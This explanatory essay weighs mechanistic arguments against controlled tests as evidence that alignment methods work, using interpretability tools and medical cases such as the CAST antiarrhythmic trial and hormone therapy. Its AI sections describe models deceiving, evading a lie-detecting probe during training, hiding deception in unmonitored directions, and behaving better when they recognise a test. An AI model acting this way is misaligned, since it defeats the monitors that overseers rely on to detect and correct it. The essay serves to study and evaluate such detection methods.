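# Mechanistic arguments and controlled tests as evidence that AI alignment methods work

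## What counts as a mechanistic argument, and what counts as a controlled test?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. An alignment method is a technique for producing such behaviour or detecting departures from it, such as training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers or monitoring a model's internal computations for signs of lying. People who propose a method usually give a mechanistic argument, which explains why the method should work given what happens inside the model or during its training. Sometimes they also run a controlled test, which compares the method with an alternative under fixed conditions. The argument and the test result do not always agree. Medicine has had the same problem for much longer, and some of the most useful terms for discussing it come from medical research.

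### What researchers can measure inside a model

Most of the systems in question are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text. Such a network consists largely of weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts step by step. The model processes an input by combining it with the weights, layer after layer. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay fixed. At each position in the text, a layer's activations form a list of $d$ numbers, which one can treat as a point in $d$-dimensional space.

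Anyone who holds the weights can record all of this, but understanding what the numbers mean is harder, because developers design the training process and not the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms. Its measurements of weights and activations, and its interventions on them, are internal evidence. Behavioural tests measure only what the model outputs or does.

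A linear probe is a simple classifier for activations. Researchers collect labelled inputs, such as true and false statements, record the activations $h$ for each one, and fit a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for one label and low for the other. The vector $w$ marks a direction in activation space. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that the model's later layers may ignore this information, and that a probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

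A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx Dz$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and nearly all the entries of $z$ are zero. In the standard version, training minimises $\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second keeps the entries of $z$ small and few, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The dictionary usually has several times more directions than $h$ has dimensions. Researchers look at the texts on which a given direction, or feature, is most active, and try to name what those texts have in common. They hope that features correspond to concepts a person can understand. They need tests to find out how well SAEs do practical jobs.

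Steering changes the model's computation while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. Researchers replace an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They often compute $v$ by subtracting the mean activation on prompts the model answers from the mean activation on prompts it refuses. If the model refuses more often with $v$ added, that is some evidence that $v$ has a causal influence on refusal. It is weaker evidence about how refusal works, since the same vector may act on several features. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction found on one task or model may fail on another.

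### From a mechanism to a benefit

The definition of a mechanistic argument comes from the philosophy of medicine. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, describes mechanistic reasoning as "an inferential chain (or web) linking the intervention" with a patient-relevant outcome through the relevant mechanisms. A patient-relevant outcome is one that makes people feel better or live longer. In one of his examples, doctors once argued that hormone replacement therapy protects against heart disease. The body absorbs the estrogen, which binds to receptors on various cells. Fats in the blood then fall, blood vessels widen and clots become less likely, so there should be fewer heart attacks and strokes, and therefore fewer deaths.

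A mechanistic argument for estrogen treatment starts from all the mechanisms involved and what the drug does to each of them, and infers that women who take it will live longer. An account of how estrogen acts on blood vessels only describes a mechanism, and Howick's central point is that such a description, even a true one, is no evidence that the treatment helps anybody. A laboratory experiment confirming that estrogen binds as described is evidence that part of the mechanism exists.

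Philosophers have used "mechanistic evidence" to mean different things. Jon Williamson, who holds that causal claims need support from mechanisms as well as from correlations, told Howick in correspondence that he meant evidence that a linking mechanism exists, which in his view even a clinical trial could supply. Howick is concerned with the inference from a mechanism to a benefit, which he accepts as evidence when its quality is high enough. The same ambiguity occurs in alignment research, where "we found a feature for deception" is a claim that something exists and "suppressing this feature will make the model safe" is an inference about a benefit. Experiments that support the first claim may provide little support for the second.

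A mechanistic argument about AI can trace a chain of causes through circuits, which are sets of components inside the model that jointly produce some behaviour. For example, one might argue that a certain group of components carries out refusal, so strengthening them will make the model refuse dangerous requests. A mechanistic argument can also rely on the incentives in training, without anyone looking inside the model. Someone might argue, for instance, that training on human ratings will favour honesty because raters prefer honest answers. This argument is still mechanistic because it infers an outcome people care about from how a process works. Its weak point is that raters can only reward answers that look honest to them.

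### An invented example, link by link

Suppose a laboratory wants to make a chatbot honest. Its researchers collect several thousand answers, label each one honest or deceptive, and fit a linear probe to the activations. They call the probe's vector $w$ the "deception direction". Then they train the model further, with an extra penalty whenever $w \cdot h$ is positive. At the end the probe's scores are close to zero on every prompt they try, and they conclude that the model will be honest once it is deployed. That conclusion needs all of the following:

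1. The answers labelled deceptive are cases of deception.
2. The direction $w$ tracks deception in general.
3. The model relies on what $w$ tracks when it deceives.
4. The penalty gets rid of the deception and does not just move it somewhere else.
5. The result carries over from the laboratory's prompts to real use.

The labels are open to doubt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Many supposed examples may be something simpler. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably closer to an opossum playing dead by reflex than to a poker player bluffing. A model told to play a liar may just be following the instruction. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts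 its earlier statements may be sincere. If the laboratory's data consist largely of such cases, its direction may represent play-acting rather than strategic deception.

Even with perfect labels, the probe could respond to things other than deception or miss some kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes of this kind flag honest answers as deceptive, and that deception takes different forms. The paper measures performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. A single all-purpose probe improved AUC by 0.032, whereas picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger gain depends on choosing probes with hindsight, so it is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, though the paper's experiments on synthetic data suggest that it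 is achievable if the type of deception is known in advance. A laboratory that penalises one direction may well leave entire types of deception unaffected.

Whether the model relies on the direction is something researchers can check from the inside. They can delete the component of each activation that lies along $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

and see whether the model deceives less. If it does, the deleted information probably mattered. If nothing changes, the matter stays open, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found such duplication when they repeatedly fitted a probe, removed its direction and fitted another. They counted 20 linear directions that encode deception in one model with 3 billion weights, and nearly 100 in some larger ones.

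This also casts doubt on the fourth link. Training can lower the penalty by making the model stop deceiving, or by shifting the relevant information to a direction the penalty does not cover while the model keeps deceiving. The probe may also go out of date, since a probe fitted to one saved state of a model tends to become less accurate on later ones. The closest real experiment is in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), which used an activation-based lie detector to help label training data and produced honest models under some conditions and evasive ones under others.

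The laboratory cannot distinguish these cases using the probe score, because the score is a surrogate outcome, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Howick mentions heart drugs, where researchers may count irregular heartbeats instead of deaths. A surrogate is a fair substitute only if it keeps tracking the real outcome under the treatment. In the invented case, the probe score may have been an excellent indicator of lying before the extra training. But the penalty acts directly on the score, and that kind of pressure can make the score stop tracking lying.

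One problem in deployment is that real users will send prompts that are out of distribution, meaning different in kind from anything in the laboratory's data. Another is that the model may recognise a test and behave better during it (evaluation awareness). The penalty could also damage abilities that share the direction with lying, such as writing a villain's dialogue or spotting a scam in a user's email.

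The method works if all five links hold, but checking them one at a time is slow and helps only if the list is complete. Comparing the finished model with a suitable alternative tests all the links together, including any missing from the list.

### The parts of a controlled test

Howick uses the term "comparative clinical studies" for studies that give some groups a treatment and others not, and count a significant difference in outcomes as evidence of an effect. These studies mostly leave unexplained how the treatment produces the outcome. A controlled test of an alignment method has the same basic structure. Researchers fix the outcome measure beforehand, then try the method and an alternative under the same conditions.

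The alternative should include a baseline, the simplest existing method for the same job. For the honesty penalty, this might be ordinary further training on honest answers. Barez and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers lack an adequate baseline, and they suggest random directions in activation space as one candidate. In the invented example, if a penalty of the same strength on a random direction makes the model just as honest, the improvement can't be credited to the deception direction. Every version should also get the same labelled examples, computing time and number of tuning attempts, because a method that its inventors have adjusted for months will often beat a baseline that they ran once.

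The comparison has to use held-out prompts, meaning prompts that were not used to fit the probe, train the model or choose the strength of the penalty. Some of these prompts should also be out of distribution, because the claim is about deployment.

Choosing the outcome before the test guards against luck. A researcher who measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one. Howick discusses a trial from 2000 in which the researcher divided 3,393 patients at random and had someone pray for one group, years after the patients had left hospital. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. Length of stay and duration of fever did, with p-values of .01 and .04, but it is unclear whether anyone had specified those outcomes in advance. The equivalent danger in machine learning is what Barez and colleagues call cherry-picking,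 the habit of reporting the examples and capabilities on which a method does well.

Blinding and known ground truth both safeguard the grading. A blinded assessor marks the answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them, so hopes for the new method cannot bias the marks. Known ground truth means that the correct verdict does not depend on the method under test. Researchers can get it by putting the relevant facts into the prompt, so that an assessor can recognise a false answer, or by using a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Neither method fully establishes whether a model is being deceptive. A false answer may be a mistake, and Smith and colleagues argue that a model organism's motives and beliefs are about as hard to establish as those of an ordinary model.

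### Patients and copies of a model

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance because patients who choose a drug, or whose doctors choose it for them, may already differ from other patients. Statisticians can adjust for a difference such as smoking if someone recorded it, but not for one that nobody noticed. Randomly assigning large numbers of people makes it unlikely that the groups differ much at the start.

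A researcher can copy a model's weights, then apply the penalty to one copy and the baseline to the other. The copies start out identical, so randomisation isn't needed to balance them. This kind of comparison is routine with neural networks, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time. Barez and colleagues describe the procedure as a forked run, in which several continuations start from one saved state and differ in a single factor. Researchers can also rerun the experiment with the same settings and inspect the resulting models afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues remark that biological systems do not allow this level of access and control.

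Chance can still affect the results. For example, runs that split off early in training can end in different solutions just because their training data came in a different order. Comparing one treated copy with one untreated copy is therefore not enough, and a careful experimenter repeats the comparison with several random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the random choices).

Tests on AI models are worse than drug trials for external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. A trial with 3,000 patients covers 3,000 different bodies, while 3,000 runs on one model are closer to 3,000 measurements of a single patient. More runs reduce the uncertainty about that model but add little evidence about the next one. There are relatively few distinct leading models, and many are similar in design and training data, so agreement among them is probably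 weaker evidence than it seems. Developers also replace or update models within months, whereas human biology stays much the same over the course of a drug trial.

Results can differ greatly between models. When Boxo and colleagues trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, the probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions of those larger models trained to reason. Someone who had tested only the smallest models would have rejected a method that worked on larger ones. The opposite mistake, trusting a method that works on today's models but fails on their successors, is more dangerous for alignment.

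## Which medical treatments had a convincing mechanism and failed in trials?

Howick illustrates misleading surrogates with antiarrhythmics, heart drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. American doctors prescribed them widely in the 1980s, often to people who had survived a heart attack. In 1989 a randomised trial showed that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate among such patients. Doctors also expected hormone therapy to protect women's hearts, but it failed in a much larger trial in 2002.

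### Antiarrhythmic drugs after a heart attack

A heart attack can damage the heart muscle and the electrical system that times its contractions. Survivors often have ventricular extra beats, in which one of the heart's lower chambers contracts before it has filled. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, quotes Howick's account of why doctors wanted to suppress them. Extra beats leave the heart pumping too little blood, and they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, an electrical disorder that soon kills the patient unless someone gives an electric shock. Large studies had linked arrhythmias with 25 to 50% of sudden cardiac deaths. Several new drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed they should prevent some of those deaths.

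There was also statistical support. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that patients with more frequent extra beats had a higher risk of death, regardless of how strongly their hearts pumped. But nobody had shown that suppressing the extra beats would reduce that risk.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 at 27 clinical centres. It was open to people who had had a heart attack and now had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that the investigators first tested whether any of the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, and randomised only the patients who responded. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people and randomised 1,727 of them. Of these, 1,455 received encainide, flecainide or a placebo, and 272 received moricizine or a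 placebo.

After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs were supposed to reduce deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on the placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo. Moricizine did no better in a follow-up trial. In the first two weeks, 17 of the 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not take it.

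The trial's first phase makes it fairly clear which step of the argument was wrong. Everyone in the comparison had already responded to a drug, so the drugs did suppress extra beats, but this did not reduce deaths. Extra beats were a good sign of which patients were in danger, but suppressing them left the danger in place, and the drugs added a new one. The honesty penalty in the invented example could fail in the same way.

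According to the final report, it was not known how the drugs killed people. Maloney mentions that antiarrhythmics can themselves cause arrhythmias and may make fibrillation easier to set off when part of the heart is short of blood. A later analysis of the trial data by Hallstrom, Anderson and colleagues (1995) fits this idea, since encainide and flecainide appeared to make episodes of poor blood supply fatal more often than moricizine did. Beta blockers, another class of drugs, do improve survival after a heart attack, but according to Maloney this benefit seems unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

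CAST settled the question only for patients like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. Extending a conclusion to a different group of patients requires separate support, whether the conclusion came from a mechanism or a trial.

### Earlier warnings, and why doctors missed them

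A smaller trial had produced the same pattern nine years earlier, in 1980, when researchers randomised 95 people with suspected heart attacks to the antiarrhythmic lorcainide or a placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that by the sixth week 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. Yet severe arrhythmias were much rarer on lorcainide, affecting 2 of the 24 patients who could still be measured, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. Death or withdrawal had removed half of the lorcainide group from that comparison, so even the apparent benefit is doubtful. The investigators attributed the deaths to chance. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons and that the results stayed unpublished until 1993.

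The philosopher Bennett Holman thinks we can learn less about mechanistic evidence from the antiarrhythmic case than Howick supposes. In Leefmann's retelling of his argument, experts disagreed about the drugs from the start. Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the idea that extra heartbeats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies then held a conference to decide what trials should measure before a drug was approved. According to Holman, the industry-supported chairman kept critical discussion off the agenda, and the panel decided it was adequate to measure whether a drug suppressed extra beats. Leefmann accepts this history without checking it.

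If Holman is right, commercial pressure explains how a disputed argument came to look like a consensus. The companies had good reason to prefer suppressed beats as the outcome to measure, since counting extra beats is much cheaper than waiting for deaths. But the inference from suppressed beats to longer lives was weak whoever promoted it.

### How many people did the drugs kill?

Howick repeats an estimate from the 2006 book *Testing Treatments* that antiarrhythmics killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, on the book's website, applies the comparison only to Americans and reports tens of thousands of deaths a year when use of the drugs peaked in the late 1980s.

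The comparison seems to go back to *Deadly Medicine*, a 1995 book by the journalist Thomas Moore. But *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) quotes Moore as claiming that over 50,000 people died in a two-year period. About 47,000 Americans died in battle during the whole Vietnam War. Moore's two-year total is slightly larger than that, but his yearly average is only about half as large. Later retellings apparently turned his two-year total into an annual rate.

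A rough calculation gives a lower figure for the two drugs in CAST. Mortality differed by 4.6 percentage points over 10 months, or about 5.6 points a year. Maloney cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the trial stopped. If all of them had faced the same added risk as the trial's patients, the drugs would have caused about 11,000 deaths a year. Many were taking the drugs for other conditions and may have been in less danger. But the calculation leaves out older antiarrhythmics, which Moore's claim includes.

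Anderson and colleagues looked for the deaths in national statistics and could not find them. Deaths from coronary artery disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no visible rise when sales of the new drugs peaked. They calculate that an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have shown up. However, total sales of this broad class of antiarrhythmics were falling slightly at the time, which suggests that the new drugs largely replaced older ones. If the older drugs were also dangerous, the switch would have changed the death rate little. The analysis is decent evidence against a sudden surge of deaths from the new drugs, but it cannot rule out a large number of deaths from the whole class. CAST is strong evidence that the drugs killed patients, but how many died nationally remains very uncertain.

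### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Doctors had better evidence for hormone therapy than for antiarrhythmics. Besides the mechanistic argument that estrogen lowers blood fats, widens blood vessels and reduces clotting, they had observational studies in which women who took hormones did better. Howick describes a 1987 study that compared 2,656 women on hormone therapy with 3,437 who were not, over at least 10 years. The women on hormones had lower mortality from every cause except cancer. Other observational studies, mostly of estrogen on its own, suggested that it cut coronary events by 30 to 50%.

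The Women's Health Initiative, a US government programme, tested hormone therapy in two placebo-controlled trials. According to the medical journal NEJM, one trial included 16,608 women with a uterus and the other included 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. The first group took either a placebo or estrogen plus progestin, a hormone that protects the lining of the uterus. The second group took either a placebo or estrogen alone. The combined-hormone trial ran at 40 centres. *Oestrogen plus progestogen increased coronary heart disease and breast cancer events* reports that neither the women nor the people assessing their health knew who was taking which treatment.

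The organisers stopped the combined-hormone trial in July 2002, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, because the increase in breast cancer had passed a safety threshold. Heart events were also more common among women taking hormones. The hazard ratio of 1.29 in the table means that these events occurred at a 29% higher rate than among women taking the placebo.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Difference per 10,000 women per year |
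|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 8 more |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 5 fewer |

These risks are small for any one woman. By comparison, CAST found roughly 560 excess deaths per 10,000 patients a year. Howick overstates the hormone therapy result by writing that women on the treatment were "more likely to die" from heart disease, stroke and other illnesses. The main excess in that trial was in cases of illness, and deaths from all causes were nearly equal in the two groups (hazard ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.18).

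Estrogen was supposed to make clots less likely, but the table shows that clots in the lungs became about twice as common. The step from blood fats to heart attacks was also weak. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* (Auker‐Howlett and Wilde, 2019) quotes the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who says that doctors had strong evidence that hormones affect blood fats, but weak evidence or none that the treatment would reduce cardiac deaths. The reason for the failure is less certain than for CAST, because the combined-hormone trial gave the women two drugs at once and most of the earlier reasoning concerned estrogen. The estrogen-only trial tests that reasoning more closely. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* reports a hazard ratio of 0.95 for heart attacks and coronary deaths over about seven years, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.16. So estrogen alone gave no overall protection,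 though it did no clear harm to the heart either.

Mechanistic reasoning was not solely to blame for the mistake about hormone therapy, since observational studies had pointed the same way. Those studies had no random assignment. Howick notes that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered, a sign that the two groups differed in ways the researchers had not captured, since estrogen is unlikely to prevent murder. Wealth or living conditions could affect a woman's chances of getting a prescription, dying violently, and developing heart disease. The mechanism probably made the biased comparison easier to believe because it offered a ready explanation for the result.

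Some researchers think the trials included too many older women to show a benefit. Under their timing hypothesis, hormones protect the heart only at ages 50 to 59, and a large share of the participants were over 60. The estrogen-only trial offers some support. Among women who joined in their fifties, the hazard ratio for heart attacks and coronary deaths was 0.63, but the confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.08 includes no effect. Procedures to reopen or bypass blocked arteries were clearly less frequent (0.55, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.86). These intervals are not adjusted for the number of subgroups and outcomes that the researchers examined. Later analyses of women who started estrogen soon after menopause found more strokes and more clots in the veins, so the overall balance of risks may be unclear even if the hypothesis is right about the heart.

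The FDA has since moved towards this view. In November 2025 it announced that it would have manufacturers remove statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings on menopausal hormone products, and it advised starting treatment before age 60 or within 10 years of menopause. This changes the advice for younger women but does not support the older claim that hormones protect the hearts of postmenopausal women in general.

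### Babies who slept on their stomachs

For decades many doctors told parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, because a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Howick lists this advice among the harmful practices that rested on a wrongly identified mechanism. Researchers overturned it without a randomised trial, by comparing babies who had died suddenly with babies who had not. Those who died were more likely to have slept on their stomachs. In the early 1990s health campaigns in several countries told parents to lay babies on their backs, and sudden infant deaths fell sharply.

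The same kind of evidence had misled doctors about hormones, but here the association was strong, it appeared in several countries, and deaths fell when parents changed what they did. An observational comparison with this much support can outweigh a plausible mechanism.

### Two reasons why the reasoning fails

Howick gives two general reasons for such failures. One is that researchers often miss some of the relevant mechanisms. His example is metabolism, which affects every drug that people swallow. He reproduces a small part of a standard chart of metabolic reactions. The chart has 49 explanatory notes, and according to some of them, the order of certain steps is unknown. If researchers do not fully know what the body turns a drug into, they cannot be sure which other mechanisms the drug will set off.

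An argument that omits a mechanism can lead to the opposite of the right conclusion even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a drug prevents one death per 100 patients by suppressing extra heartbeats and causes five by triggering fatal rhythms (the numbers are invented). The description of how it prevents deaths is correct, but the drug kills four more people per 100 than it saves. Studying the suppression of extra heartbeats in more detail would not reveal this.

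The other reason is that known mechanisms can respond unpredictably to an intervention. Howick's main example is the paradoxical response, where a drug helps some patients and worsens the same condition in others. He cites a 2006 list by Hauben and Aronson of 67 drugs that sometimes do this. The antiarrhythmics in CAST fit the description, since they suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths from arrhythmia. The list shows that such responses are not isolated cases, but it doesn't show how common they are among patients, since a listed drug may still help nearly everyone who takes it.

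Chance makes prediction even harder. Most smokers never get lung cancer, even though smoking causes it by a fairly well-understood mechanism. When a treatment acts through several such pathways, some helpful and some harmful, its overall effect depends on how strong each one is and how they interact, which a diagram of the pathways usually doesn't show.

Howick picked his cases because they had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often reversals happen. He grants that deeper knowledge of mechanisms might in principle solve both problems, but doctors have repeatedly been wrong about what established mechanisms would do under treatment. Solomon is more pessimistic. She argues that learning more about the mechanisms of cystic fibrosis mainly revealed how complicated they were and did not make the effect of a treatment easier to predict.

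## When can mechanistic reasoning stand in for a trial?

Solomon thinks that mechanistic reasoning can suggest treatments to test in trials but cannot show that those treatments work. Howick discusses similar failures but would let good mechanistic reasoning replace a trial in some cases. Other philosophers think that doctors need evidence about mechanisms even when they have trials.

### The Russo-Williamson thesis and its rivals

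In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine requires two things. Williamson (2019) states the view more carefully in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*. To establish that A causes B, researchers normally have to establish that A and B are correlated, and that some mechanism links A to B and can account for the correlation. By "correlated" he means that B still depends on A once researchers hold fixed every potential confounder (a variable that correlates with both, as wealth may have done in the hormone studies). "Establish" is also a high standard, because researchers must be confident that later evidence will not overturn the claim.

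The argument for the thesis is that a correlation can pass these checks and still have another explanation, such as a confounder nobody thought of. Williamson cites the example of mobile phones and cancer. The largest study found more of certain cancers among the heaviest users, and a large Swedish study had similar results. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak. Williamson says the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) therefore considered chance or bias the most likely explanation and did not treat causation as established.

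The evidence-based medicine (EBM) movement asks doctors to base decisions on an explicit assessment of the best evidence. Its proponents rank types of evidence, with randomised trials at or near the top. A 2011 ranking from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts mechanism-based reasoning on the lowest level, and one American teaching guide puts animal and laboratory research below expert opinion. Howick works within this tradition but thinks such rankings undervalue mechanistic reasoning. He thinks a good comparative study can establish on its own that a treatment works, but that good mechanistic reasoning can occasionally do so without a comparative study of the final outcome.

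### What the historical cases show

Russo and Williamson supported their thesis with historical cases. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis compared groups of patients and found that antiseptic procedures reduced childbed fever, but other doctors rejected his findings, arguably because there was no germ theory yet to explain them. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking with lung cancer, but the link was fully accepted only after researchers had worked out the mechanism.

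Howick thinks these cases count against the thesis. Many mothers and babies would have lived if doctors had acted on Semmelweis's figures, and earlier restrictions on smoking would have lengthened many lives. Doctors wanted a mechanism, but the history doesn't show that they were right to wait for one. Williamson can accept most of this because he separates establishing a claim from acting on it as a precaution. If an action has few downsides, as antiseptic washing does, or if doing nothing may do great harm, people can reasonably act before anyone has established that it works.

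General anaesthesia is a harder case for the thesis, because doctors rely on it without fully understanding how it works. They also used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain. Williamson replies, as he did to Howick, that evidence that a mechanism exists is enough, and he argues that clinical studies can supply it by elimination. If enough good studies find a large correlation, and researchers can rule out bias, confounding, chance and reverse causation, the remaining explanation is that the treatment acts through some mechanism, even if nobody can describe it. He adds that studies rarely meet all these conditions.

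Howick had already objected to an earlier form of this reply. He thinks it is circular to infer a mechanism from a trial unless one separately assumes that every real effect has a mechanism. He also argues that evidence that a treatment "makes a difference" is already evidence of causation. The second objection is weaker against the 2019 version, which requires only evidence of a correlation with potential confounders held fixed, and such a correlation may still not be causal. But if the trials are large and well run, both philosophers will usually advise accepting the result. They are more likely to disagree when the trials are poor or missing, or when the result conflicts with established science.

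The retroactive prayer trial is an example of such a conflict. Its author wrote, apparently in jest, that no known mechanism could explain the result but that the trial's design and significant p-values proved an effect. Williamson argues that the trial cannot establish causation because well-confirmed science rules out any mechanism by which a prayer could shorten a hospital stay that ended years earlier. Howick replies that the trial's own flaws are enough to dismiss it. It is unclear whether the outcomes were chosen in advance, and the median hospital stays differed by only one day, which a small undetected bias could produce. This is fair, but doctors would probably take the same figures more seriously if they came from a drug trial. Williamson also points out that for some specific homeopathic treatments the only available studies are positive, so readers can't always count on a conflicting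 study to expose a false result.

When trials exist but are poor, a mechanism may help readers interpret them. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde discuss how doctors treating hepatitis C replaced the drug interferon with a version attached to a large polymer. The polymer keeps the drug in the body longer but can also make it bind less well to its target, so the mechanism alone could not settle which version was better. A review of 27 trials found that more patients cleared the virus on the new version, but it rated every trial at high risk of bias. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde argue that the two kinds of evidence together justified the change, because the trials indicated the net effect and the mechanism made bias a less likely explanation for it. They call this reinforced reasoning. The example is not very convincing, because the only blinded trial found no advantage for the new drug, and knowing that a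 drug stays in the body longer does little to show whether unblinded researchers exaggerated its benefit.

A better example is extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which oxygenates blood outside the body and is used for newborns whose immature lungs can't supply enough oxygen. According to Williamson, observational studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. Researchers still ran randomised trials. The only baby in the first trial's control group died. At least five more trials followed, and more babies in their control groups died. Williamson thinks the trials were unnecessary because the mechanism was well established and the effect was very large. The apparent benefit of hormone therapy was much smaller, so confounding could more easily have produced it.

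### Howick's criteria and the blocked airway

Howick proposes two criteria that mechanistic reasoning must meet before it can support a claim about a treatment:

1. Knowledge of the mechanisms is "not incomplete". Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and have established how they behave when someone intervenes on them.
2. The inference explicitly takes into account that the mechanisms are complex and work only with some probability.

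His example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, that obstructs the airway and makes breathing difficult. Radiotherapy can shrink it. The argument that radiotherapy will help the patient breathe has four steps:

1. Radiotherapy shrinks the goitre.
2. A smaller goitre obstructs the airway less.
3. A less obstructed airway lets the patient breathe more easily.
4. The treatment does nothing else that cancels the benefit.

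Strong clinical evidence supports the first step. The second and third follow from the mechanics of breathing, which are simple and well understood. The fourth step failed for the antiarrhythmic drugs, but here comparative studies had found no paradoxical responses or severe side effects. Radiotherapy can make the thyroid swell for a short time, so Howick claims a benefit only in the longer term, which is the sort of allowance his second criterion requires. Researchers ran a trial anyway, published in 2008, and found that breathing improved. Howick questions whether the trial was ethical.

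Solomon would object that mechanistic accounts often seem complete when they are not, and that nobody can tell in advance whether a hidden mechanism will interfere. The goitre argument largely survives this objection because its fourth step relies on a study that records side effects, which can detect harm from unknown mechanisms as well as known ones. But the example then depends on clinical studies at both ends, and mechanistic reasoning only has to support the short inference from a smaller goitre to easier breathing. Howick has shown that doctors can sometimes do without one more trial, but not that they could have done without trials altogether.

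### Stronger standards for evidence about mechanisms

During an epidemic doctors may have to choose treatments before good trials are available. Aronson, Auker-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions*, apply a programme called EBM+ to this problem. Its supporters, who include Williamson, want reviewers to assess studies of mechanisms as systematically as they assess trials and to give the two equal standing. According to the paper, reasoning is strong when researchers have established the key features of all the relevant mechanisms. Ideally they would do the following for each feature:

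- show that it operates in different types of relevant cells or tissue, and in living animals of several species
- show that strengthening it changes a measurable outcome, and that weakening or removing it does too
- produce these changes by different means, such as different drugs and the deletion of a gene
- show that the size of the effect depends on the dose, at doses that could occur in a living body.

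It also helps to know where in the body the mechanism operates, how it develops over time, and whether genetic differences or other drugs alter it predictably.

The treatments doctors tried for MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease, did not meet this standard. A combination of interferon and ribavirin stopped the virus multiplying in cell cultures and seemed to help infected rhesus macaques. But these monkeys get only mild MERS, without the severe lung damage seen in human patients, so their recovery was weak evidence. Mycophenolic acid worked even better in cell cultures, and some patients also received it. But it suppresses the immune system, and researchers later found more deaths among marmosets given it. Aronson and colleagues think a proper review of its mechanisms would have kept it out of clinical testing.

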